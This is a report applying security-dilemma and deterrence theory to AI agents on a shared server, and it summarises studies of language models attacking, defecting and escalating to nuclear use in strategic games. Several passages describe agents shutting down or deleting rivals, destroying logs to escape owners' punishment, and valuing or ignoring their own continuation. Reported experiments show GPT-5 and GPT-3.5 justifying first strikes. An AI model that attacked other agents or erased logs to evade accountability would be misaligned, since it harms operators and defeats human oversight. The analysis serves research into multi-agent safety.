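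In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem that can arise even when no state wants conquest. One state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours arm as well because they cannot be sure of its motives, which can leave all of them less safe.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied the same kind of fear. A common example is an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it. A small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect as each player reacts to the other's fear.

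### When an agent strikes first

Pre-emption means attacking first because one expects an attack. Suppose two agents share a server and each can shut the other down. Their payoffs are the same as in the earlier stag hunt between two agents with α = 0.5.

| | Other agent holds back | Other agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds back** | 4.5 | 0 |
| **Agent attacks** | 3 | 1.5 |

Each number is the payoff of the agent that chooses the row. If q is the probability that the other agent attacks, holding back yields 4.5(1 − q) on average and attacking yields 3(1 − q) + 1.5q. So attacking is better when q is above one half. At q = 0.6, for example, attacking yields 2.1 and holding back yields 1.8.

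The probability at which an agent switches to attacking is its trigger point. In any stag hunt it is

trigger point = (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

where R − T is what the agent loses by attacking a peaceful partner and P − S is its fear. Both are 1.5 here. If a backup raises S, the payoff for holding back against an attacker, from 0 to 1, the trigger point rises to three quarters. If an attack would also destroy customer data and S falls to −6, the trigger point drops to one sixth. An agent in that position attacks even when it thinks the other will probably leave it alone.

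Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, considers the strongest driver of the dilemma to be how much an actor would lose if others exploited its cooperation. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may leave a stag hunt to chase a hare, even if he trusts his companions. But a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

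### Attack, defence and how to tell them apart

Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state protects itself make others less secure. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping lanes could also raid any country with a coast, whatever Britain intended.

The severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. This includes whether a state gains more security by spending a given sum on attack or on defence, and whether it is better to strike first or to absorb a blow. The second is whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Jervis combines these conditions into four possible worlds. The software examples in the table are this report's own illustrations.

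| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | "Doubly dangerous". Each agent needs administrator rights to protect its work, and with those rights it can permanently delete the other's. | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel secure. Both agents have administrator rights, but backups beyond their reach limit the damage. |
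| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Agents protect their work by locking their own files, but locks are easy to break. | "Doubly stable". Agents lock their own files, and the locks hold. |

The situation is most dangerous when agents cannot tell why others act as they do and the first to act wins. Even a peaceful agent then has reason to act like an aggressive one. For example, it may ask for administrator rights, and the other agent sees the request but cannot tell why it was made. Backups reduce the danger even if neither agent learns anything about the other's motives, because they make a first strike less useful.

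The agents' beliefs about these conditions may matter more than the facts. Jervis argues that before 1914 European leaders thought attack had a large advantage, so each side felt pressure to move before the other had mobilised. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. Jervis suggests that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory, and neither side would have given the other a reason to strike. By the same logic, having a backup does little to reduce an agent's fear of attack if the agent doesn't know about it.

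An agent can also overlook the peaceful option. Jervis cites a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did. It left out the possibility that neither would, which made building look like the obvious choice.

Critics of the theory object that most weapons serve for both attack and defence, and that the balance between the two is too vague to explain much. The first objection applies to a lot of software, since permission to stop a runaway process also lets an agent stop a rival's. But unlike states, agents on a shared system have a designer above them who can often separate the two uses, for example by letting each agent stop only the processes it started.

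### How fear spreads

So far both agents have had the same trigger point, and each has known it. Usually an agent knows only its own trigger point. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of agents always attack and that the trigger points of the other 90% are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two agents from this population meet, and neither knows which kind the other is.

Each agent knows that the chance of attack is at least 0.10, so agents with trigger points below 0.10 will attack too. They make up a tenth of the 90%, which raises the expected chance to 0.19. Agents with trigger points between 0.10 and 0.19 then attack as well, and the chance rises to 0.271. If x is the chance at one step, the chance at the next step is 0.1 + 0.9x, which keeps rising toward 1.

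Now suppose that 40% of agents never strike first, even if they expect an attack, and only 50% have trigger points spread from 0 to 1. The next step is 0.1 + 0.5x, and the process levels off at 0.20.

| Step | 10% always attack, 90% have spread trigger points | 10% always attack, 50% have spread trigger points, 40% never strike first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.175 |
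| 7 | 0.522 | 0.198 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.20 |

Agents can reason through all of these steps before anyone has acted. If h is the share of agents that always attack and d the share that never strike first, the chance of attack settles at h/(h + d). If no agents are committed to never striking first, that chance reaches 1 even when only 1% always attack. If 40% are committed to never striking first, cutting the share that always attack from 10% to 1% would reduce the chance of attack from 20% to about 2%.

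The illustration is a special case of Baliga and Sjöström's model in *The Hobbesian Trap*, in which each player has a private cost of attacking, gains μ from attacking a peaceful opponent and loses d by holding back against an attacker. Players whose cost is below μ always attack, and those whose cost is above d never do. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with μ at 0.1 and d at 0.6, the equilibrium chance of attack is also 20%. If the highest possible cost is below d, no player is certain to hold back, and every player attacks, however few have costs below μ.

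How much trigger points vary matters as much as the number of aggressors. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, derive a "multiplier condition" under which fear spreads through the whole population. Roughly, the players who have decided to attack must always be numerous enough to alarm the next most nervous ones. Suppose instead that the peaceful 90% all have a trigger point of one half, like the two agents on the server. The 10% who always attack then alarm nobody, and the chance of attack stays at 0.10. Copies of one model may therefore be less prone to a gradual spread of fear than a mixture of models, provided that each copy knows it is dealing with copies. But if some event pushed the chance of attack they expected above one half, they would all attack together.

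The fear also has to be mutual. If both sides know that one of them is sufficiently reluctant to attack, there is an equilibrium in which that side holds back and so does any opponent that is not set on attacking. A designer might create this shared knowledge by making one agent's instructions visible to the other, although instructions do not fully determine what an agent wants.

This does not apply to every kind of conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, contrast the stag hunt, in which "aggression feeds on itself", with chicken, in which a few aggressors make the others more likely to back down.

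### Messages, provocations and inspections

Talking may not remove the fear of attack, even though most of the agents would prefer peace. Every agent, including one that plans to attack, wants the other to hold back. If all of them therefore claim to be peaceful, the claim carries no information.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* nevertheless describes an equilibrium in which messages affect whether players attack. Very aggressive players and peaceable players both send a friendly message, because each wants the other side to hold back. Moderately aggressive players send a hostile message because they most want to match the other player's action, and sending it lets them predict what that action will be. If both messages are hostile, both players hold back, since neither can be a very aggressive player, who would always attack. If only one is hostile, both attack. If both are friendly, peaceable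 players hold back and accept a small risk that the other player is very aggressive and will attack.

This works because the moderately aggressive players have separated themselves from the rest. Fear of a few aggressors had spread through them to the peaceable majority. When players who always attack are rare enough, messages reduce the chance of conflict from certainty to almost zero. However, the result shows only that such an equilibrium exists. There is always another in which everyone ignores the messages, and it is hard to see why agents would settle on a code in which mutual threats lead to peace. Baliga and Sjöström also limit the claim to games like the stag hunt. They hold that talk beforehand is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is dominant.

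An outsider's messages can make matters worse. *The Hobbesian Trap* adds a third party that wants one player to attack and can only make a public statement. A provocative statement leads each player to expect more aggression from the other, so neither can safely ignore it alone, even though both know what the third party wants. Silence is also alarming, because it may mean that the player is already going to attack and doesn't need to be provoked. Two agents that read the same message board could be vulnerable to this even if both recognized the message as an attempt at manipulation.

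Removing uncertainty about weapons does not always help either. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a large country must decide whether to attack a smaller one that may have dangerous weapons. A fearful large country attacks when it thinks the weapons probably exist, so a small country without them should invite inspectors. A greedy one attacks when it thinks they probably don't exist, so a small country that has them should show them to deter an attack. A small country that does not know which motive it faces may do best by revealing nothing. At some levels of doubt, neither a fearful nor a greedy opponent attacks, and compulsory inspections would then cause attacks that secrecy had prevented. Requiring every agent to publish its permissions could have the same effect if some of the agents reading them were greedy.

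### A security dilemma played by language models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how language models behave when an attack is possible at any time. In every round, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, without seeing the other's choice. If either attacked, the game ended after that round. The prompt ranked the possible outcomes without giving them numbers. Attacking while the other did nothing was best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally doing nothing while the other attacked.

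In the baseline version, two agents played at most ten rounds but did not know how many there would be. Each of the other three versions changed one thing. One added a third agent, one told the agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, and one let them post public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls war. The rates for individual models in each version follow from the averages and differences he reports.

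| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known last round | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rules. GPT-5 almost always fought. Sonnet never fought in the baseline, but it fought in every game in which the last round was known in advance.

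Most wars began in the first round: 51 of 52 in the baseline, 33 of 34 in the version with messages, 59 of 65 with three agents and 60 of 80 with a known last round. The agents that attacked in that round had no evidence about their partner's conduct. In the baseline, both agents attacked in 27 wars and only one did in the other 25. With three agents, more than one attacked in 51 of 65 wars, and all three did in 33.

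The models also wrote down a private reason for each choice. In one baseline game, GPT-5 argued that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet held back in the first round to test whether the two players could establish a pattern of cooperation, and later argued that attacking would give up a series of good outcomes for a single better one. When the models knew which round was last, they often reasoned backwards from it. Attacking is best in round ten because no round follows, so holding back in round nine can't preserve peace, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

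In the version with messages, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly promised to do nothing and asked its partner to do the same. But in another game, one GPT-5 agent proposed cooperation and the other replied that attacking was the dominant strategy and that it was attacking now.

### Greed, fear and the rules of the game

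Chupilkin interprets the results as a security dilemma, in which a third agent increases the fear of attack and messages build trust. But he ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that attacks in the first round may fear its partner or may want to exploit it. GPT-5 gave both reasons when it wrote that attacking would get it the best outcome against peaceful agents and avoid the worst against hostile ones.

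A small change to the prompt could separate fear from greed. If the prompt ranked peace above attacking a peaceful partner, the game would be a stag hunt, and fear would be the only motive left to attack. A model that still attacked in most games would be acting out of distrust or habit. If the attacks stopped, greed would be the better explanation for the original result.

The prompt also doesn't state whether payoffs add up from round to round, so it is unclear which game the agents are playing. If they do add up, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten peaceful rounds are worth 30, while attacking a peaceful partner in the first round is worth 5. An agent whose partner will either attack at once or never attack should then hold back unless it is about 96% sure of an attack. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the partner does. Sonnet's talk of a series of outcomes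 fits the first interpretation, and GPT-5's claim about a dominant strategy fits the second. The gap between the two models may therefore come from how they read the rules rather than how much they trust others.

The same gap in the rules affects the most dramatic result, the wars in all 80 games with a known last round. An attack ends the game, so an agent that attacks in round nine forfeits its payoff from round ten. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that add up, reasoning backward from the last round still favours attacking. Both agents will attack in round ten and get 1, so peace in round nine leads to 3 + 1 = 4, which is less than the 5 from attacking a peaceful partner. If attacking a peaceful partner paid only 3.5, the ranking of the payoffs would be the same, but peace in round nine would be worth more than an attack. A ranking alone therefore does not show that agents should attack from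 the start. The models may have recognised a textbook problem and given the answer that is correct for an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after a defection.

Adding a third agent leads to more wars partly because three agents have more chances to start one than two. If the copies of each model had attacked independently and as often as in the baseline, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war. In fact, 81.3% did, and most of the difference comes from Sonnet, which fought in six of 20 games instead of none. That rise could still reflect fear. In the stag hunt on the shared server, an agent with one partner attacks if it thinks the partner is more than 50% likely to attack. With two partners, either of which could ruin it, the agent attacks if it thinks each is more than about 29% likely to attack.

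The result for messages is the hardest to reconcile with Chupilkin's explanation. He argues that messages reduced conflict through reassurance and reciprocity, but agents could read a message only in the rounds after it was sent. First-round wars fell from 51 to 33, and each version had only one later war, so the whole reduction came before any agent had read a message. The remaining wars were mostly one-sided, which Chupilkin takes as a sign that messages work best against mutual first strikes. But when fewer agents attack, two are also less likely to attack at the same time.

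The mention of a public channel may have primed the models to cooperate, or they may have held back because they expected to coordinate later. Neither explanation would show that one agent's reassurance calmed another. Letting agents exchange messages before the first choice would test directly whether reassurance has that effect.

The agents' written reasons are less informative than they seem. Chupilkin sorted them by recurring phrases and classed 27.9% of the baseline entries as precautionary, compared with 34.4% in the games with three agents. But each agent wrote an entry every round, so a peaceful game produced 20 entries and a first-round war only two. The baseline games produced 666 entries, about 186 of them precautionary, but agents attacked only 79 times, so more than half of the precautionary entries must have come from agents that held back despite worrying about the worst outcome.

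Chupilkin cautions that the private reasons are text produced under instructions and may not reveal how a model reached its choice. He also does not claim that states would behave as the models did. The order of the four versions stays the same whichever model he leaves out. After adjustment for differences between models, a third agent raises the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points (standard error 4.7), and messages lower it by 22.5 points (standard error 5.8). These checks make it unlikely that chance or a single model produced the pattern.

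These results do not show what would happen with a different prompt. Chupilkin argues that nobody can sample from all possible prompts and that even small changes in wording may create a different game, so we should not expect identical percentages. But one added sentence may have removed most of GPT-4o's attacks in the survival simulation, so it would be worth running a few versions that keep the ranking and replace the word "attack".

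The rule that an attack ends the game also removes a major reason for restraint, because the attacked agent can never strike back. The attacker could still lose the peaceful rounds that might have followed. On a real shared server, an attack would usually not end the interaction. An owner could restart an agent that had been shut down, and the restarted agent could find out from the logs who had attacked it.

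## Fear of retaliation: repeated play and deterrence

Even a self-interested agent may have reason not to attack an agent that can retaliate. For example, the two self-interested agents that share a server face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If they meet only once, both flood the server. If they meet every day, each can respond to a flood today by flooding the server tomorrow, so an agent that exploits the other may later lose more than the 2 extra units it gained.

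### How likely the next round has to be

Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose the other agent plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects in every later round. An agent that always cooperates with it can expect a total of

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w)

An agent that defects gets T once and P in every round after that:

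T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP / (1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w turns this into R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, and solving for w gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Chance of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | Total from always cooperating | Total from always defecting |
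|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

Neither agent needs any concern for the other, and sellers can hold up a price agreement with the same threat.

The threat makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that expect defection will still defect. At w = 0.75, two grim-trigger agents get 12 each and two agents that always defect get 4 each. If one of each kind meet, the defector gets 8 and the other gets 3. These totals have the order of a stag hunt. Repetition has removed the gain from defecting against a cooperator (greed), but an agent still loses by cooperating with a partner that always defects (fear). The fear is small, since an agent choosing between the two strategies should choose grim trigger unless it is more than 80% sure that its partner will always defect. At w = 0.9 that figure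 is 94%.

### Tit for tat, errors and forgiveness

Permanent punishment is harsh when the defection may have been a mistake. Tit for tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so a partner that returns to cooperation suffers only one round of punishment.

An agent that defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates again gains T − R in the first round. It loses R − S in the next, when it cooperates and its partner retaliates. Cooperating throughout is therefore better when

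w ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

which is 2/3 for the agents on the server. The threshold is higher than 0.5 because the punishment is shorter. The same ratio appeared earlier as the weight α that an agent must give to a cooperator's payoff before it will stop exploiting it. Tit for tat turns the partner's loss in this round into the agent's own loss in the next, so a self-interested agent that expects another round with probability w treats a cooperator as if it cared about it with weight w.

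The weakness of tit for tat is that it retaliates against errors as well as attacks. Suppose a network fault causes agent A to flood the server once. Agent B floods it the next day in response, while A holds back because B did so the day before. The two then keep taking turns, each earning 5 one day and 0 the next, so their average falls from 3 to 2.5. A second error can either restore peace or leave both flooding the server every day. If errors are rare and random and play lasts long enough, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter with both flooding. Each agent then averages 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

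B would have done better to forgive the first flood. At w = 0.9, the cycle of revenge is worth about 26 to B, while forgiveness is worth 30. But if B always forgave, A could exploit it every day, so B has to forgive often enough to end cycles but rarely enough to discourage deliberate attacks. Generous tit for tat does this by forgiving at random. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) matched language models against a version that forgives a defection 10% of the time. Two agents using this version would take about ten rounds on average to end a cycle.

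An agent can forgive more often when the relationship is likely to last longer. If it forgives a defection with probability g, it retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the condition becomes w(1 − g) ≥ 2/3. At w = 0.9, an agent can forgive up to about 26% of defections without making occasional cheating worthwhile. At w = 0.75, the limit is 11%, just above the 10% that Payne and Alloui-Cros used.

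Another strategy in their tournament, win-stay, lose-shift, recovers from an error without randomness. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. However, an opponent that always defects can exploit this strategy every other round, because the strategy keeps returning to cooperation.

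### Why a known last round undoes the threat

The threat of retaliation fails if both agents know they will play exactly ten rounds. Both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, so neither can punish or reward what the other does in the ninth. Both will therefore defect in the ninth round too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Chupilkin's models often gave this backward reasoning for attacking.

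The argument holds only if each agent is sure that the other will reason the same way. Suppose an agent thinks its partner either plays grim trigger for all ten rounds or always defects. Against grim trigger, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32, while defecting throughout earns 14. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Cooperating at first is worthwhile if the chance of grim trigger is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. A designer who wants agents to cooperate should still avoid announcing when their interaction will end, so that cooperation doesn't depend on this doubt.

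### Do language models respond to the threat?

An agent that cooperates only because it fears retaliation should stop cooperating when retaliation becomes impossible. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested several models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were 10 for exploiting a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

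GPT-4 started by cooperating and, after the program's one defection, never cooperated again. The result hardly changed when the researchers relabelled the options, described the payoffs as dollars or added a cover story. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving, and its moves match grim trigger. But the program never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned 10 points in each of the nine remaining rounds instead of the 8 it would have earned by forgiving. A self-interested agent that had noticed this would have made the same moves. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the program would play, it defected from the first round, which again earned it the most points.

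Two further results count against fear of retaliation as the reason for GPT-4's cooperation. GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, when cooperating could no longer bring later gains, or when the chance that play would continue changed. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may lack the ability to reason backwards from the end or plan far ahead. They also limited each answer to a single token (a word or part of one), which left no room for written reasoning. GPT-4 did resume cooperating when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

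Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance of another round more systematically. Language models and ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger, played prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The researchers gave the models this probability in the prompt and told them to maximise their total score. In these three conditions w was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so grim trigger could support cooperation only in the first two. The table shows how often each model cooperated, in per cent.

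| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1 | 47.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9 | 80.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6 | 87.1 | 95.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the formula predicts for a self-interested agent. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when defecting carried the least risk of retaliation, so that risk cannot explain its cooperation in that condition. In a sample of the models' written reasons from the 75% condition, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of 148 cases and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of ending but still chose to cooperate because it "could foster trust".

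Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Successful strategies also gained copies from one phase of a tournament to the next, so the models met different mixes of partners in different conditions. Even so, the fall in Gemini's cooperation from 76.8% to 2.2% is hard to attribute to the partners alone, because in the 75% condition Gemini never cooperated after the first round, even when both players had just cooperated.

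The models also differed in how they treated a partner that had exploited them. When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 3.4% of the time in the round after being exploited, and GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time. In a separate tournament made up mostly of language models, the rates were 9.1% for Gemini, 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 62.6% for Claude 3 Haiku. The last two are well above the 26% at which occasional cheating starts to benefit the cheater, so a partner that noticed the pattern could have exploited both models.

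Forgiveness rose to 11.0% for Gemini and 23.4% for GPT-4o mini when the researchers kept adding a player that moved at random. Forgiving can be the right response to a cooperator that defects by mistake, but a random player's moves do not depend on its partner's, so the best reply to it is to defect every time.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that grim trigger punished Gemini 2.5 Flash for experimenting with defection. Gemini averaged 21.9 points per match against grim trigger and 37.7 against win-stay, lose-shift. Luck in the length of the matches probably explains part of this gap. No agent can earn much more than 3 points a round from win-stay, lose-shift, so the 20 matches against that strategy must have averaged about 12 rounds or more, although the expected length was just under 10.

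### Deterring a single attack

Some attacks are too large for the exchange to continue as before. If one agent permanently deletes another's work, the victim cannot wait for the next round to reply in kind. Deterrence then depends on a single act of retaliation. Let G be what the attacker gains, L what it loses if retaliation comes, and r the chance that it comes. The attack is worth G − rL on average, so a self-interested agent holds back when

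r > G / L

Suppose an agent can gain 2 by shutting down its neighbour and taking its share of the server. If the neighbour's owner finds out, the attacker loses its own access, a penalty of 10. The threat deters the attack if the chance of retaliation is above 20%. Raising the penalty to 20 would lower the required chance to 10%.

The chance of retaliation, r, is the probability that the victim is willing to retaliate multiplied by the probability that it is able to. If the owner would act on 90% of proven attacks, r starts at 90%. But the attacker may be able to destroy the logs that identify it, which on the server amounts to a disarming strike. If destroying the logs works half the time, r falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, which is still enough to deter the attacker. If it works 80% of the time, r falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, which is not enough.

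A victim willing to retaliate therefore needs evidence or weapons that survive the attack. A large arsenal does not help if the first strike destroys it or if nobody believes the victim would use it. If deterrence requires a 20% chance of retaliation, a victim that is only 15% likely to retaliate fails to deter an attack even if no first strike can disarm it.

### When the fear of retaliation invites a first strike

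So far the would-be attacker has felt safe doing nothing. If it fears an attack, waiting is also risky. Suppose that being attacked first would reduce its payoff by 10, that it estimates the chance of this at q, and that striking first would prevent it. Its expected payoff is then −10q from holding back and still 2 − 10r from striking, so striking is better when q is above r − 0.2.

| Chance that a first strike disarms the victim | Chance of retaliation (r) | Value of striking first | Strike if the expected chance of being attacked is above |
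|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | −7 | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | −2.5 | 25% |
| 80% | 18% | 0.2 | Strike in any case |

The middle row is the dangerous one for agents that don't want to fight. Retaliation is likely enough to deter an agent that feels safe, but not one that puts its chance of being attacked above a quarter. Its neighbour may be making the same calculation. Each agent's ability to retaliate then gives the other a reason to attack, because each would rather destroy the other's means of striking than wait to lose its own.

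More destructive weapons solve only part of this problem. If retaliation and a first attack each do 100 units of damage instead of 10, the trigger point in the middle row rises from 25% to 43%. No increase in damage can push it above 45%, which is the chance that retaliation happens.

Making retaliation harder to prevent is more effective. If a copy of every log goes to a machine that neither agent can reach, r returns to 90% and the trigger point to 70%. Neither agent has reason to fear the copy, since it cannot be used to attack. By contrast, an agent that gains the power to erase its neighbour's logs makes its own attack less risky and gives the neighbour a reason to act first. A third party that punishes attackers can help in the same way as the copied logs, because disabling the victim does not disable the punisher.

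### Which motives the threat presupposes

Deterrence also depends on the victim's motives. Retaliation comes after the attack, and it may leave the victim worse off than doing nothing. In repeated play it can still benefit the victim by discouraging later attacks, but after a single encounter a self-interested victim would not retaliate at a loss. Concern for others weakens the threat further, because a victim with a positive α counts part of the attacker's loss as its own. A spiteful victim, with a negative α, is more likely to carry out its threat.

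L covers only losses that matter to the attacker. If an agent does not value its own continuation or the resources it would have after the attack, its L is zero when the threat is to shut it down or take those resources. Even certain retaliation would then not outweigh a small gain. Other threats could still deter such an agent. The reservoir agent that cared only about fish would accept its own deletion, but it might hold back if retaliation would dry out the river.

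Some agents already behave as if shutdown would not deter them, so a threat that works on one model could fail on another. In Masumori and Ikegami's treasure experiment, some models always crossed deadly poison to finish their task, while others usually refused.

*Agents in many copies.* Suppose an attacker is one of 100 copies that contribute equally to the same goal, and that losing all of them would set the goal back by 10. Shutting down only the attacker sets it back by 0.1, far less than the 2 gained by attacking. A victim that is 90% likely to retaliate would have to shut down at least 23 copies to deter the attack. If each copy cared only about its own continuation, the number of copies would not matter, because the attacker would lose the full 10 by being shut down and the threat of shutting it down alone would be enough.

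An operator could withdraw all 100 copies after an attack by any of them. A copy that cares about the shared goal would then face the full loss again, but the threat is weaker if other copies are likely to attack anyway, because a copy that already expects the whole group to be shut down loses little by joining in. If the chance of retaliation is 90%, the threat no longer deters a copy that believes the others are more than about 78% likely to cause the shutdown whatever it does.

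*Agents that end with the task.* An agent that stops running when its job is done is always close to a known last round. If an attack finishes the job, the agent will no longer be running when any punishment comes. An agent that values the result might still care about having its work reversed. But if retaliation only takes back the gain, L equals G, and the agent ends up no worse off than if it had not attacked, even when retaliation is certain. To deter the agent, retaliation has to take away more than the attack gained.

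In that case it may be better to threaten someone who will still be there, such as the agent's user. A user who has to pay for the damage has reason to choose a more careful agent or limit its permissions. The agent itself will respond to the threat only if it treats the user's loss as its own.

### Nuclear threats between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of deterrence among language models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, which date from 2023 or earlier, escalated initially and built up their military forces.

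Four of the models rarely or never launched nuclear attacks. In the scenario without an initial conflict, such attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, 0.20% of Llama-2-Chat's and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. The figure was 7.08% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In one run, GPT-3.5 gave a rival's new means of retaliation as its reason for attacking. The rival had just acquired nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack to "neutralize their nuclear threat".

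*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more detailed simulation with later models. In 21 games, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they would do, but could then do something else.

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Of 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, warnings and strikes, only 25% led the opponent to de-escalate. The figure was 18% after the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for the battlefield.

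Payne's numbers measure something closer to compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent give up something it is already doing. They do not measure how often deterrence fails, because deterrence succeeds when an attack never happens, and such successes leave no nuclear action to count. Comparing these numbers with how often opponents backed down after conventional attacks would show whether nuclear threats had any extra effect.

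The rules of the game also gave the models little reason to back down. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear exchanges damaged both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner. In the inequality, G was large and L was small unless a model gave weight to losses that the game did not count. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, which Payne finds alarming. Training may have contributed, as he suggests, but under these rules a concession usually gave the opponent territory.

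GPT-5.2's results fit the part of the theory about willingness. In games without a deadline, it had the stronger nuclear force but lost all four games against the other models. Its opponents rated it as highly credible, but they expected it to show restraint. When a force has almost no chance of being used, r is close to zero even if the force is large.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
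|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. As the deadline approached, it reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". A deadline weakens deterrence because it leaves no time for retaliation and because a side about to be defeated has less to protect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

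The deadline may not have caused all of this change. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story. Claude's typical peak level of escalation was about the same with and without a deadline. If a deadline were enough to remove restraint, Claude should have escalated further too, although it already escalated so far without one that it had little room to go higher.

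Payne also concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played each other, each rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With one such game per model, the contrast is better evidence about what each model was expected to do than about the effect of credibility. Credibility calms an opponent if the promise is to hold back, but may persuade it to escalate first if the promise is to escalate.

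A model that tries to limit its retaliation may still escalate further than it chose to. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. Both times it had chosen a lower step, but its opponent saw only the larger attack.

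## Reading other agents' motives: hostility, error or a conflicting task

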